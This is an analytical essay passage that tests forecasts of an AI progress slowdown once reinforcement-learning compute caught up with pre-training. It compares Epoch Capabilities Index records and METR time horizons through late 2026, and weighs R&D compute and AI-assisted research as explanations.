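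### Two forecasts from 2025

In a May 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Josh You extrapolated from the single increase in RL compute between o1 and o3. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that it would grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. Josh You was more confident about compute than about capability. He wrote that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case progress could continue, and that a stall could come earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems.

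In November 2025, Ord thought that RL compute at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached pre-training compute. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which cheap RL growth would end. He thought most further gains would come from models reasoning for longer, so a continued rise in scores doesn't refute his forecast if inference compute rose too.

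### When RL should have caught up

The date depends on how far RL was behind and how fast it grew:

months to catch up = gap / (1/m − 0.05)

The gap is the number of powers of ten between RL compute and the largest training runs, and m is the number of months RL compute takes to grow tenfold. The largest runs grow fourfold a year, or about 0.05 powers of ten a month, which is the 0.05 in the formula. With a hundredfold gap and tenfold growth every four months, RL compute catches up in 2 / (0.25 − 0.05), or 10 months. The table counts from o3's release in April 2025.

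| Time for RL to grow tenfold | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | August 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| 4 months | September 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| 5 months | November 2025 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
| 12 months | October 2027 | April 2030 | October 2032 |

Epoch AI considered RL compute growing tenfold every three to five months. At those rates, it catches up by July 2026 in eight of the nine cases. At tenfold a year, which is still fast, catching up takes at least two and a half years.

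Epoch AI's forecast relied partly on its overestimate of DeepSeek-R1's RL compute, which put R1 only 2.2 orders of magnitude below a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP. With DeepSeek's published settings, the gap is 4.2 orders of magnitude. If o3 had started with that gap, RL compute would have caught up with the frontier between July 2026 and August 2027. o3's RL run was probably much larger than R1's, but the correction makes the early dates less certain.

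Measuring compute in chip time instead of FLOP has the opposite effect. If RL runs at a fifth of the speed of pre-training, the gap in chip time is 0.7 orders of magnitude smaller than the gap in FLOP, and RL catches up about two and a half to five months sooner. Chip time is the better measure here because it determines what a company can afford.

### How large a slowdown to expect

Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 2.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is near the low end of the plausible range. Growing RL compute a thousandfold a year would then add 7.5 points a year, and growing it fourfold would add 1.5. If nothing else changed, a drop from the first growth rate to the second would slow the index from 14 points a year to about 8.

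Pre-training growth might speed up at the same time, though. If it rose from 1.6-fold to fourfold a year, it would add back 3.7 points, for a total of nearly 12 points a year. Over six months, the difference between 12 and 14 points a year is only one point, while the 90% interval for one recent model is often about five points wide. The test can therefore detect a severe slowdown but not a mild one.

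### The index up to November 2026

In September, Epoch AI published a trend of 14 points a year, based on 13 record-setting reasoning models ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Splitting the data into shorter periods and adding the newest model shows that the pace was uneven.

| Period | Best score at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 136.6 to 147.1 | 18 |
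| April to October 2025 | 147.1 to 150.3 | 7 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 150.3 to 162.5 | 18 |
| June to November 2026 | 162.5 to 174 | 27 |

The slow half-year in 2025 looks like the predicted slowdown, but the pace then recovered. The slow period included July, when xAI reported RL at the scale of pre-training, and the release of GPT-5, which scored only 2.9 points more than o3 although Ord infers that it used ten times as much RL compute. A similar slowdown occurred in the summer of 2026, when no model beat Claude Fable 5 between early June and mid-August, and the best score fell two points below the trend. These rates of progress are rough because each period is short and begins and ends with a single model.

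The summer lull ended with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on its release on 9 November. The September trend gives about 168 for that day, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval is about 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that this is one data point. Epoch AI had also changed how it calculates the index, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

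If RL had caught up in February 2026, a date in the middle of the first table, and growth had then dropped to 8 points a year, the best score in November would have been about 163, or about 166 with faster pre-training. The actual record is well above both.

Ord's forecast comes closer. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and 15 months at the old pace of 6 points a year would bring the record to 157.5. Two more tenfold increases in RL compute, at 2.4 to 6 points each, would raise it to between 162 and 170. That leaves at least 4 points for longer reasoning or another cause. Longer reasoning contributed, since OpenAI's Pro versions, which use extra inference compute, set four of the records since October 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points more than standard GPT-5.5. But the standard versions also improved, from 150 for GPT-5 to 158.7 for GPT-5.5, or about 12 points a year.

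### Time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. The new figure could reflect a slight slowdown, but the estimate had already changed by about as much in January because METR enlarged its set of tasks.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the doubling time might change too.

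Judging a forecast after a few months is risky when the data are this noisy. In January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, the longest horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks again.

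### RL may still be catching up

If RL still used much less compute than pre-training in late 2026, a slowdown would not be expected yet, and its absence would not refute the missing-input hypothesis. But there is little evidence that RL compute was still that small. Ord thought the largest developers were already close to spending equal compute on the two a year earlier, and secondary reports suggest that Cursor's post-training used more compute than the pre-training of its base models.

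A late date also limits how fast RL can have grown. At fourfold a year, the largest runs would have grown ninefold in the 19 months between o3 and Claude Fable 5.2. If RL began 100 times smaller than those runs and had still not caught up, it grew less than 900-fold over that period, or about 73-fold a year. Each tenfold increase in RL would then have to add at least 4 ECI points to explain the whole rise in pace that began in 2024. If RL began only 10 times smaller, each tenfold increase would have to add more than 6 points, slightly above the plausible range. So this defence works only if RL started far behind or each tenfold increase added a lot.

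### Better RL and larger base models

RL may have caught up but become more productive, as Epoch AI argued in its reply to Ord. However, to keep adding 7.5 points a year while its compute grows only fourfold a year, RL would have to add 12.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, more than pre-training does. A steady supply of better methods and tasks could make up the difference, but then they would explain much of the gain, instead of RL compute.

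Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, with RL as the example, rather than from greater research effort. On that view, the rise in returns was real.

Pre-training may have started growing again too. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-5.5 used a new and larger base model. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.2 points more than GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, while the trend predicts a gain of 1.9 over that time. However, this is a small difference between two uncertain scores. Epoch AI also notes rapid improvement in what models can work out in a single pass through the network, without writing out steps. RL doesn't seem to drive this improvement, which may require larger models. If pre-training is behind the recent gains, that weakens the RL explanation but not a broader version of the missing-input hypothesis, since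 outsiders have few compute figures for closed models after early 2025.

### More compute for experiments

Total compute kept rising, but there is little sign that it rose faster. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, which made the current record-holder, does not explain the latest speed-up.

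That leaves R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for 45% of the increase. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same way attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI labour and 36% to R&D compute. If R&D compute had not increased, AI would have had to multiply effective labour by 3.5 to double the pace of progress.

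Tadepalli's argument resembles the original hypothesis about RL, except that the uncounted input is experiments. Its weak point is that it infers the extra R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. The company's total compute spending had been growing about fourfold a year and grew at nearly the same rate in the first half of 2026, so any extra compute for research must have come mostly from other uses or arrived after June.

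### AI that speeds up AI research

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could also fit a single jump with no change in the rate of progress, and the case for a faster rate depends on unreleased models.

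METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the current speed-up is a guess. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. RL could well be one of them. METR also thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

AI assistance could also hide the slowdown that the forecasts predicted. Suppose the end of cheap RL growth had cut the underlying pace from 14 to 8 points a year, and AI assistance had then multiplied it by 1.9. The index would have risen by about 15 points a year, so the old trend would have appeared to continue. In that case, RL compute could have driven the gains of 2024 and 2025 even though progress never slowed.

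Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that the speed-up is plausibly due to AI and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026) judges in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. That judgement is less secure if Tadepalli is right about R&D compute.

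### Why outsiders can't date the convergence

Among the leading companies, only xAI has said when its RL compute reached the level of its pre-training compute, and its chart doesn't state its unit. The date probably differs between companies, which would make a slowdown harder to see in a record that combines them. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records up to June 2026, but Anthropic set the one in June and the one in November. Even if OpenAI's RL growth had ended by then, a competitor at an earlier stage could have kept the trend going. The delay between training a model and releasing it is also unknown.

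Newsroom America reports that the gains in METR's November results are still strongest on tasks with checkable answers. This is slight, indirect evidence that RL was still contributing after most of the forecast dates, but it doesn't show how much compute RL used.

Anthropic has the necessary figures. According to a passage from METR's assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave METR data on pre-training, RL and the training compute used for each. But Anthropic had much of this removed from METR's published report, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.
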